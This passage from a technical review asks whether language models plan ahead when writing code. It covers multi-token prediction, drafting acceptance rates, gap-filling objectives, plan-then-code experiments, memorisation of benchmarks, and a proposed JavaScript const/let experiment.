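Training a model to predict several tokens at once may also improve its ability to use earlier text. Gloeckle and colleagues tested whether small models trained on children's stories could complete an invented name that had already appeared in the story. Models trained to predict the next two tokens did this much better than those trained to predict only the next one. The advantage disappeared at about 100 million parameters, however, so it does not by itself explain the gains in much larger models.

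The multi-token loss is also not necessary for lookahead. In the path-finding experiments described earlier, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found information about upcoming points in models trained with either the next-token or the multi-token loss.

Multi-token prediction has since become a common part of pretraining, in models such as DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3. The newest analysis of what it teaches is *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026), which splits the training signal in two. Let **p** be the model's early prediction for a later token and **x** the token that actually appears. Let **q** be the model's own prediction for the same token once it has read everything before it. If *W* is the matrix that turns hidden states into scores, the gradient at the early prediction is:

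*W*ᵀ(**p** − **x**) = *W*ᵀ(**p** − **q**) + *W*ᵀ(**q** − **x**)

The term with **p** − **q** pulls the early prediction towards the one the model will make when it reaches that position. The term with **q** − **x** is the error that remains even then, and an early position can hardly be expected to do better. This error made up about 80% of the extra gradient in the shared layers and was much noisier than the useful **p** − **q** term. Teoh's method, *Soft-MTP*, removes it from those layers.

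Teoh pretrained three models with 1.2 billion parameters on educational web text, discarded any extra heads, and then trained all three on Python in the ordinary way. The table shows the percentage of problems for which at least one of 16 or 64 attempts passed the tests.

| Pretraining | HumanEval, 16 | HumanEval, 64 | MBPP, 16 | MBPP, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 28.9 | 39.0 | 47.8 | 58.8 |
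| Standard multi-token | 31.7 | 40.9 | 48.3 | 59.8 |
| Soft-MTP | 32.0 | 43.9 | 47.9 | 61.0 |

On HumanEval with 64 attempts, the scores correspond to 64, 67 and 72 of the 164 problems. The improvement is modest. Both multi-token models were slightly worse than the ordinary one at next-token prediction in pretraining, so better next-token prediction does not explain the improvement. This makes it more plausible that the models benefited from learning to anticipate later tokens.

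The choice of measure limits what we can conclude about planning, because a model given 64 attempts can guess an early token differently each time and succeed once by luck. A model that prepared for later code should do better on the first attempt in particular, but Teoh does not report the first-attempt score.

### How many tokens a model can guess early

Multi-token prediction can also make models faster. The model drafts several tokens in one step, checks them in the next, and keeps those that match what it would have generated one token at a time. The number it keeps indicates how far ahead the text is predictable.

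*Your LLM Knows the Future* (Samragh, Kundu and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested this on Tulu3-8B, an open model that had received only ordinary training. The researchers left its weights unchanged and appended up to eight special mask tokens to the text, each standing for a later token. They trained small added components, active only at the masks, to predict these later tokens. The table gives the average number of tokens accepted per step, including the ordinary next token.

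| Benchmark | Type of task | 1 mask | 4 masks | 8 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 1.86 | 3.87 | 5.35 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 1.84 | 3.75 | 5.22 |
| AlpacaEval | Chat | 1.61 | 2.31 | 2.52 |
| IFEval | Chat | 1.55 | 2.16 | 2.39 |
| MMLU | Knowledge | 1.54 | 2.18 | 2.38 |
| PopQA | Knowledge | 1.48 | 1.85 | 1.91 |

Samragh and colleagues give the range as about 1.5 to 5.2, although the figure for code is slightly higher. With eight masks, the model accepted more than twice as many tokens per step on code as on chat.

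Samragh and colleagues suggest that this result arises because code and mathematics are more predictable, which is a simpler explanation than the model planning further ahead when it writes code. Most of the tokens in `combine` can be predicted from the text before them, and each one that a drafting method guesses correctly counts in its favor.

Each mask is a new position that passes through every layer and can attend to all the earlier text. A correct guess therefore shows that the model can work out the later token with extra computation and a little training, but not that the hidden state at the last real token already contained it. Without the training, the correct later tokens in one example were merely among the 200 most probable.

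Other results suggest that code's advantage in drafting depends on the model. When Gloeckle and colleagues used their extra heads for drafting, the model accepted 2.5 of every 3 suggested tokens on code. Generation became 3.0 times faster on code and 2.7 times faster on ordinary text, a much smaller difference than in the Apple experiment. Teoh's largest Soft-MTP model, trained on web text, accepted 1.64 drafted tokens per step on mathematics and 1.70 on web text. Teoh did not test drafting on code, but the mathematics result shows that formal text is not always easier to draft.

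Average acceptance also gives no special weight to the tokens that matter for planning. It would be more useful to start just before a forward-looking choice, such as the `1` in `combine`, and count how often the draft already contains the operator that justifies it. That would be evidence only of prediction, unless changing the drafted operator also changed the starting value.

### Estimating how much of a gap remains

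When a model fills a gap in existing code, the prompt already includes the code after the gap, but the model still has to write something that leads smoothly into it. *Planning-Aware Code Infilling via Horizon-Length Prediction* (Ding, Ding et al., 2024) argues that models often fail at this because they do not plan how the missing code will end. Ding and colleagues therefore trained models to estimate, after each token, what fraction of the missing code remained.

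If the missing piece has *M* tokens, the correct answer after *t* of them is

*y*ₜ = (*M* − *t*) / *M*

After the second token of a five-token gap, for example, the answer is 0.6. A small output layer turns the hidden state **h**ₜ into an estimate between 0 and 1, and training adds the size of its error to the ordinary loss *L*_NTP:

*L* = *L*_NTP + 0.1 × Σ*ₜ* |σ(**w**ᵀ**h**ₜ) − *y*ₜ|

Here **w** is the weight vector of the added layer, and σ maps the result into the required range. The model writes code without this layer, so the method adds no computation at that stage.

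This objective requires a kind of lookahead, because the model cannot predict the fraction without some estimate of the total length. But it requires little lookahead at the start. After one token, the correct fraction is 0.98 for a gap of 50 tokens and 0.995 for a gap of 200. The two gaps become easy to distinguish only after the model has chosen many of the tokens.

Ding and colleagues continued training four code models, with and without the new objective, and tested them on SAFIM, a set of gap-filling problems in four programming languages. The last column gives results for the models trained without the objective when a rule cut off their output at the right kind of program structure.

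| Model | Ordinary training | With length prediction | Ordinary training, output cut by rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 47.7% | 50.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 61.4% | 61.9% | 63.2% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 53.4% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 56.5% | 57.9% | 59.7% |

Length prediction improved every model, but the rule helped each of them more. The rule cannot make a model plan better, since it acts only on code the model has already written. Many of the original failures must therefore have come from writing too much after a correct answer. Length prediction may help mainly by teaching the model when to stop.

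The largest relative gain is ambiguous in the same way. On RepoEval, which tests models on filling gaps in real Python projects, StarCoder2 7B reproduced the missing code exactly in 23.3% of cases, up from 18.8%, a relative improvement of 24%. One extra line spoils an exact match, so a model can also score higher by stopping in time.

Two other tests suggest some benefit beyond stopping at the right place. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B repaired 39 of 313 real Java bugs, up from 33, although the larger DeepSeek model repaired only one more than before. On CRUXEval, where a model has to work out a function's input or output, scores rose by between 0.2 and 2.7 percentage points. CRUXEval extracts a short value from the model's response, so where the model stops should matter less. Ding and colleagues attribute these gains to better planning, but they could also reflect a better understanding of the existing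 code.

### Plans written before the code

A written plan is the simplest way to supply lookahead. If the plan specifies a running product starting at 1, the constraint on the `1` in `combine` becomes backward-looking, because the model can copy it from the plan.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested how much such plans help and whether the same model has to write both parts. Their procedure was:

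1. A planner reads the problem and writes a short numbered plan that covers the data structures, control flow and main operations. It may not include code, alternatives or deliberation.
2. A coder, which may be a different model, reads the problem and the plan and writes the program.
3. The researchers repeat this with three plans for each problem and average the results. For comparison, the coder also solves each problem without a plan.

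The models ran with their optional reasoning modes off at both stages. The experiment used 175 problems from LiveCodeBench, which asks for complete programs, and 217 from Code2Bench, which asks for single functions. The table gives some of the LiveCodeBench scores.

| Coder | No plan | Its own plan | GPT-5.6-Sol's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6% | 25.0% | 50.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30.3% | 27.6% | 52.0% |
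| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.9% | 48.2% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.1% | 56.6% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.7% | 66.9% | 66.9% |

Plans from a strong model had a large effect on scores. Wang and colleagues gave twelve coding models plans from Qwen3.5-27B, two DeepSeek models and GPT-5.6-Sol, and scores rose in 93 of 96 comparisons across LiveCodeBench and Code2Bench. Gains were smaller on Code2Bench, where GPT-5.6-Sol's plans raised Qwen3-4B from 24.9% to 34.6%. Plans sometimes lowered scores, as when Qwen3.8-27B fell from 58.3% to 50.9% on LiveCodeBench using plans from its weaker predecessor, Qwen3.5-27B.

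A model's own plan was much less useful. Using one gave better results than writing the code directly in only 11 of 28 comparisons across both benchmarks. For GPT-5.6-Sol on LiveCodeBench, the gain was equivalent to about two problems.

These results are relevant to whether a written plan replaces unwritten lookahead or only reveals it. A plan from a stronger model gives the coder something it lacked, since the coder then solves problems it could not solve alone. But the coder may have lacked the algorithm rather than the ability to foresee its own code, just as a person who plans well can still need a hint about how to solve a problem.

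A model's own plans are the better test because they add no outside knowledge. If the models could not look far enough ahead without writing, then writing a plan first should have improved most of them. Most did not improve, which suggests that these short plans supplied little that the models could not already use while writing code. This does not show that the models had already formed the plans internally, because the ban on deliberation may have produced poor plans, and a poor plan can commit a model to a mistake it would otherwise have avoided.

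On one problem, Qwen3-8B planned to sort an array and count how often each number would be the smallest or largest in a group. It could not write a correct program with or without this plan. Ministral-3-8B also failed on its own but succeeded with Qwen3-8B's plan, so the plan was good and Qwen3-8B failed in carrying out the details.

Wang and colleagues measured only the finished programs, so their results don't show whether a written plan reflects a choice the model had already made. To find out, researchers would need to examine the hidden states before the plan begins. If changing a representation of "sort" in those states changed both the plan and the program the model writes without one, the plan would reflect an earlier choice.

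Writing a plan still requires some lookahead, because the model also writes the plan from left to right, and the first step has to suit the later ones. Looking ahead is easier in a plan, which is short and leaves out most of the detail, but a model that chooses a data structure in step one still has to pick one that supports an operation in step four.

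## How evidence from code differs from evidence from verse

The best-documented case of planning in a language model is Claude 3.5 Haiku writing a rhyming couplet, while the most direct causal study of code used Gemma-2-2B and short Python functions. The models differ, but verse and code also allow different experiments and expose researchers to different mistakes.

| Question | Rhyming couplet | Short Python function |
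|---|---|---|
| What checks success? | A pronouncing dictionary, applied to the last word | Tests, applied to the whole program |
| Is the goal already in the prompt? | Usually only its sound | Often, either as a token or as a description |
| How predictable is the text? | Less predictable on average | More predictable, especially punctuation and keywords |
| How many endings would do? | Several words, and the line can change to suit them | Several programs, but all must behave the same way |
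| What is the goal token? | A distinctive word, such as "rabbit" | Often a common symbol, such as `1` |
| Is there a natural place for a plan? | The newline before the second line | No single place |

A pronouncing dictionary makes rhyme easy to score. Jacopin used one to compare the last words of lines from the final stressed vowel onward. This directly measures whether the model reached its goal, but a line of nonsense also passes if it ends on the right sound. Program tests also cover the early tokens, so they catch errors such as starting a running product at 0. But they don't show which token caused a failure, and they accept any program that behaves correctly. If an intervention removed a planned `*=`, the model could still pass by calling Python's `math.prod`. Experiments on code therefore need to record the planned token and the test result separately.

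Code prompts also tend to contain more of the answer. "Rabbit" is not in the first line of the couplet, so the model has to find a word that rhymes with "grab it" and makes sense with the carrot. In the sorting problem studied by Nainani and colleagues, the prompt refers to the "second value" of each tuple, and the model repeated that phrase in its docstring before writing any code. Because the prompt expresses `1` only as the word "second", the rule against counting tokens already in the text does not exclude it. A feature for "1" may therefore be little more than a translation of "second" into Python's numbering.

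Common symbols make this problem worse. A feature for a common digit is more likely to be active by accident than a feature for the word "rabbit", because few texts lead to that word.

A poem can end in many acceptable ways, so Lindsey and colleagues could inject "green" and see whether the model wrote a line that led up to it. A programming task usually requires one particular behaviour, so injecting a new goal tends to produce a wrong program. Nainani and colleagues only suppressed features, and a program can fail after suppression for many reasons. Using two similar tasks that need different code would solve this problem, because each goal would then be correct for one of the tasks.

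Researchers studying verse can also decide, before they see any results, to look for a plan at the newline before a rhyming line. In code, the plan could just as well be at any of a function's many newlines, a colon, an opening bracket or a word in the request. Searching all of these places increases the likelihood of finding an effect by chance.

### Repetitive code

Source code is repetitive, and a model can predict much of it from familiar patterns. Hindle and colleagues proposed in 2012 that code is regular enough for statistical language models to predict well, an idea known as the *naturalness hypothesis*. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) summarises the early measurements, which were made with n-gram models that predict each token from the few before it. In those measurements, the entropy of Java was about 3 to 4 bits lower than that of English.

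Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, and each additional bit doubles the number of equally likely choices. A gap of 3 to 4 bits therefore makes Java 8 to 16 times more predictable than the natural-language text. Gaps of roughly 2 to 5 bits also appeared with other programming languages, other natural languages and neural models.

These averages are a poor guide to the tokens that matter most for planning. *Combining Code Embedding with Static Analysis for Function-Call Completion* (2020) cites findings that variable and function names account for most of the entropy in code, while syntax tokens make code look more predictable. A model may predict every bracket in `combine` with near certainty but split its probability between 0 and 1 for the starting value.

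Grammar is not the only cause of repetition. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) found similar repetitiveness in legal and technical English, and in English written by second-language speakers. An ordinary couplet may not represent prose in general, let alone code.

More recent measurements suggest that predictability also depends on the context and on the model's experience. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that as models read more of a text, some next tokens became almost certain. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), two models wrote programs for graphics processors in CUDA, a widely used language, and in TVM IR, a less familiar compiler representation. Entropy was higher in TVM IR for all seven operations tested. Neither study compares code with prose, so the size of the gap between them for current models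 is unclear.

A model can appear to plan when an early token and a later one belong to the same familiar pattern. Functions that find the largest number in a list often start with `max_num = 0`, loop over the numbers, and compare each one using `>`. A probe on the first line could therefore predict the `>`. Suppressing a feature for the whole pattern could remove both `max_num` and `>`, so the model could also pass a causal test for planning. But the model may not have represented `>` when it wrote the first line. The pattern could have made that line likely, and each line could then have made the next likely.

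Researchers can distinguish planning from reliance on common patterns by using tasks that look alike but need different early tokens, such as a running sum and a running product. They can also choose cases where the most common pattern is wrong. A model that relies on that pattern should then make predictable mistakes.

Verse has stock phrases too, but an experimenter can avoid many of them by choosing an unusual first line. Even an unusual programming task is usually solved with ordinary loops and assignments.

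Repetition does not rule out planning, however. A model that sees the same kind of program many times has many chances to learn which early choices suit its later code, but also to learn a shortcut that does not require planning.

### Memorised solutions

MBPP, the benchmark used in the Gemma study, consists of basic problems. According to *MHPP* (2024), the people who wrote them could use internet references, and many of the problems appear on sites such as GeeksforGeeks. A leakage-detection tool flagged 65.4% of the test set as contaminated.

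Estimates of how many benchmark solutions appear in training data depend on what counts as a match. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) looked for solutions that matched training code perfectly, either as text or in meaning. It found 3.6% of MBPP's solutions in the Pile and 20.8% in the Stack, a large collection of source code.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, used a broader definition, counting a training example as a *semantic duplicate* if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the benchmark problem. They searched 1% of the pretraining data for Olmo 3, an open model, and all of its later-stage training data, and found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem. Standard methods for removing benchmark problems from training data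 caught only 0.57% of the duplicate pairs, even when combined.

None of these figures is for Gemma-2-2B, whose training data Google has not released, but they make it likely that the model had seen close variants of many of the problems.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested what such duplicates do. Before extra training, Olmo 3 solved 46.4% of the MBPP problems. They then trained it on material based on half of them:

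| Extra training | Problems in the trained half | Problems in the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% |

Training on exact copies helped almost exclusively with the copied problems, as would be expected from memorisation. Training on semantic duplicates helped with both the duplicated half of the problems and the other half, although standard errors of about 3.4 points make the smaller gains uncertain. It also raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%. The model seems to have learned something more general from the semantic duplicates than the solutions to particular problems.

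A memorised solution can look planned because its early tokens suit its later ones. If a model has memorised all of `combine`, it will always write `acc = 1` and later `*=`. A probe could predict the `*=` in advance, and an intervention that disrupts the memory could remove both. Yet each part of the program may simply prompt the next, without the model representing what comes later.

A model can, however, both recall a memorised program and plan. If recalling the program activates a representation of `*=`, and that representation helps produce the `1`, the model meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning even though it did not invent the solution. Evidence that a problem was in the training data therefore makes correct code weaker evidence of planning, but does not refute a claim of planning.

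Semantic duplicates raise a different problem because they need not share the benchmark's wording or code. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Its reference solution uses a stack, while a duplicate that Spiesberger and colleagues found uses recursion. A model trained on the duplicate would learn an approach but not the exact tokens of the reference solution. It could recognise the type of problem, choose a familiar first line and improvise the rest.

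For very basic problems, it is hard to tell a memorised solution from a common pattern. In *TRACER*, Di, Huang and Zhang (2026) classify pairs of tasks as functionally identical, nearly identical, sharing the same logic, or unrelated. They then discard trivial tasks such as summing a list, because these recur throughout textbooks and tutorials, so a match does not necessarily mean that a benchmark leaked. This removed 18.61% of the flagged pairs.

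Models can memorise verse too. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) show in *Learned or Memorized?* that GPT-4o's ability to complete a well-known Shakespeare poem fell abruptly when they made small changes to the text, while its performance on a recent news article declined gradually. But recall probably does not explain the carrot couplet, because Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a different, coherent line when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit".

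Djiré and colleagues applied the same idea to code by making progressively larger changes to a prompt and recording the biggest drop in performance. On one MBPP problem, StarCoder2 was more sensitive to these changes than CodeLlama. They acknowledge that high sensitivity can also mean that a model never understood the problem well, so the test alone does not identify memorisation.

Changing what the task requires gives a more useful comparison. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, altered one piece of logic in each solution from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with 378 problems, and rewrote the description to match. A model that relies on recall may then return the old solution. They combined two signs of this into an index:

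*HMI* = *S* × max(0, 1 − *A*_new / *A*_old)

Here *S* is the average similarity between the model's new answers and the old reference solutions, and *A* is the model's accuracy on the new or old tasks. For example, if the average similarity is 0.6 and accuracy falls by a tenth, the index is 0.06.

For general-purpose Qwen-2.5 models, the index fell from 0.072 at 0.5 billion parameters to zero at 32 billion. It was 0.060 at 1.5 billion and 0.019 at 3 billion, the sizes on either side of Gemma-2-2B. The larger models mostly adapted to the new tasks, although the 32-billion-parameter version specialised for code scored 0.035. Zhang and colleagues stress that the index measures behaviour and does not show whether a problem was in the training data.

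Rewritten coding tasks could help separate recall from planning inside a model. If the model is planning and the new task needs a different token, the planned token should change, and so should the earlier tokens that prepare for it. If features for the old token stay active and the model repeats the program it wrote for the original task, recall is the better explanation.

### What carries over from verse

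The rhyme experiments show that a model trained mainly to predict the next token can learn to plan, but not that the same model plans its code. Planning did not transfer reliably even between similar tasks in ordinary language, such as choosing "an" in English and "la" in Spanish.

A model that improvises verse may still plan code. Gemma-2-2B improvised its completion of the carrot couplet, but a model's training data may include many more programs than couplets. Nainani and colleagues note that coding tasks are well represented in Gemma 2's training data.

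Findings about where a model stores a plan also transfer poorly from verse to code. Evidence that a model does not store a rhyme at the newline tells us little about whether it stores an algorithm at the start of a function.

The experimental lessons from verse apply better to code. Steering in code will probably have the most effect next to the output, as it did with Jacopin's random directions. Jacopin also repeated the steering procedure on copies of Gemma with random or shuffled weights, and the original effect almost disappeared. Studies of code could use the same check to make sure their methods do not find plans in a model that has learned nothing.

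### A test using const and let

JavaScript declarations can test planning with fewer of these complications. Researchers can give a model two prompts that differ only in whether the program must later reassign a variable, then check whether the model declares that variable with `const` or `let`.

No published study appears to have run such a test. The closest work is by Vasson and colleagues, whose variable roles include the *fixed value*, a variable that keeps the value it starts with, but they did not study how a model chooses a declaration.

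*ChopChop* gives an example of the mistake such a test would be designed to catch. A model wrote `const divisors` on the second line of a TypeScript program, then wrote code to change the variable on the ninth. The declaration was valid until the later line conflicted with it. *ChopChop* describes such cases as rare, which is another reason to construct them deliberately.

The following design is a proposal. One of its prompts would be:

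```javascript
// The list runs from smallest to largest. Return the largest number.
// First declare x as items[0]. At the end, return x.
function pick(items) {
```

The model should now write `const` or `let`. The value `items[0]` is the first number in the list, which here is the smallest. A later line must therefore change `x`, so `let` is correct. If "Return the largest number" becomes "Return the smallest number", `x` already has the right value and `const` is enough. The variable's name and starting value are the same in both prompts, so neither indicates which keyword is correct.

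One word still could. Programs that search for the largest number often update a variable, so "largest" may make `let` more likely out of habit. Reversing the list removes this shortcut:

| Order of the list | Return the smallest | Return the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest to largest ("up") | `const` | `let` |
| Largest to smallest ("down") | `let` | `const` |

Each request now goes with each keyword once. To rank the right keyword higher in all four prompts, the model has to combine the request with the order of the list.

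For each prompt, let ℓ = log(*P*(`let`) / *P*(`const`)). The following score measures how strongly the choice depends on the need to reassign `x`:

*I* = ½ [ℓ(up, largest) + ℓ(down, smallest) − ℓ(up, smallest) − ℓ(down, largest)]

If the word "largest" always raises ℓ by the same amount, that amount is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. A general preference for `let` cancels as well. A clearly positive *I* therefore means the choice responds to the need for a reassignment.

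The full experiment would have six steps:

1. **Check that the model can do the task.** Supply the correct keyword, let the model finish the function, and run tests. Otherwise a wrong keyword could come from failing to understand the problem.
2. **Measure the choice.** Calculate *I*, then repeat with similar tasks, such as finding the shortest or longest word in a sorted list.
3. **Probe for the later assignment.** At the `{`, train a probe on "up" lists to predict whether the model will reassign `x`, and test it on "down" lists. A probe that has only learned to detect "largest" will get almost every new case wrong.
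4. **Patch between prompts.** Replace the hidden states at `{` in a `const` prompt with those from the matching `let` prompt. Repeat this at other positions between the request and the keyword.
5. **Separate the need from the words.** Average the hidden states **h** at `{` over many prompts of each type, calculate the direction **v** below for each layer, and add it to the hidden states in the `const` prompts.
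6. **Fix the keyword.** Supply `let` by hand, add **v** at `{` again, and see whether the model writes a later assignment to `x`. Both versions of the program are valid after `let`, so the keyword does not force the result.

The fifth step is necessary because a patch could simply carry the word "largest" from one prompt to the other. The direction **v** uses the same signs as *I*, so the separate effects of the request and the list order largely cancel:

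**v** = ½ [**h**(up, largest) + **h**(down, smallest) − **h**(up, smallest) − **h**(down, largest)]

The controls can follow Jacopin's. Random directions with the same length as **v** should not produce the same changes, and patching a prompt with its own state should change nothing. Patching between the two prompts that both need `let` should not change the keyword. It would also be sensible to follow Jacopin in setting the criteria for success before running the main tests and calculating the smallest detectable effect.

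The combination of results would determine the interpretation:

| Choice of keyword | Effect of adding **v** | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| `let` for all four prompts | Neither the keyword nor the later assignment changes | Hedging |
| Depends mainly on one word, with *I* near zero | No consistent change | Cue-reading |
| Correct for all four prompts | The keyword changes, but the later assignment does not when `let` is supplied | Cue-reading from a combination of words |
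| Correct for all four prompts | The keyword changes, and so does the later assignment when `let` is supplied | Planning |

A model could write `let` every time and still represent the coming assignment. If adding **v** changed the assignment but not the keyword, that would be forward planning without backward planning.

A negative result would also need careful interpretation, because the model might draw on the request directly when it reaches the keyword, without using the state at `{`. The fourth step covers several positions for this reason. The instructions are also artificial, since a programmer would normally take the last item directly instead of storing the first and replacing it. Some models may fail to follow them, and the first step would exclude those cases.

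Even with the result in the last row, the direction **v** might represent the fact that the first item is the wrong answer, rather than the reassignment itself. The model could work out both the keyword and the assignment from that fact. One useful test would be to try **v** in a function that counts matching items, where the variable has to change even though its starting value of 0 is not a wrong choice from a list. If **v** also affected `let` and the later update there, it would be much more likely to represent the reassignment.
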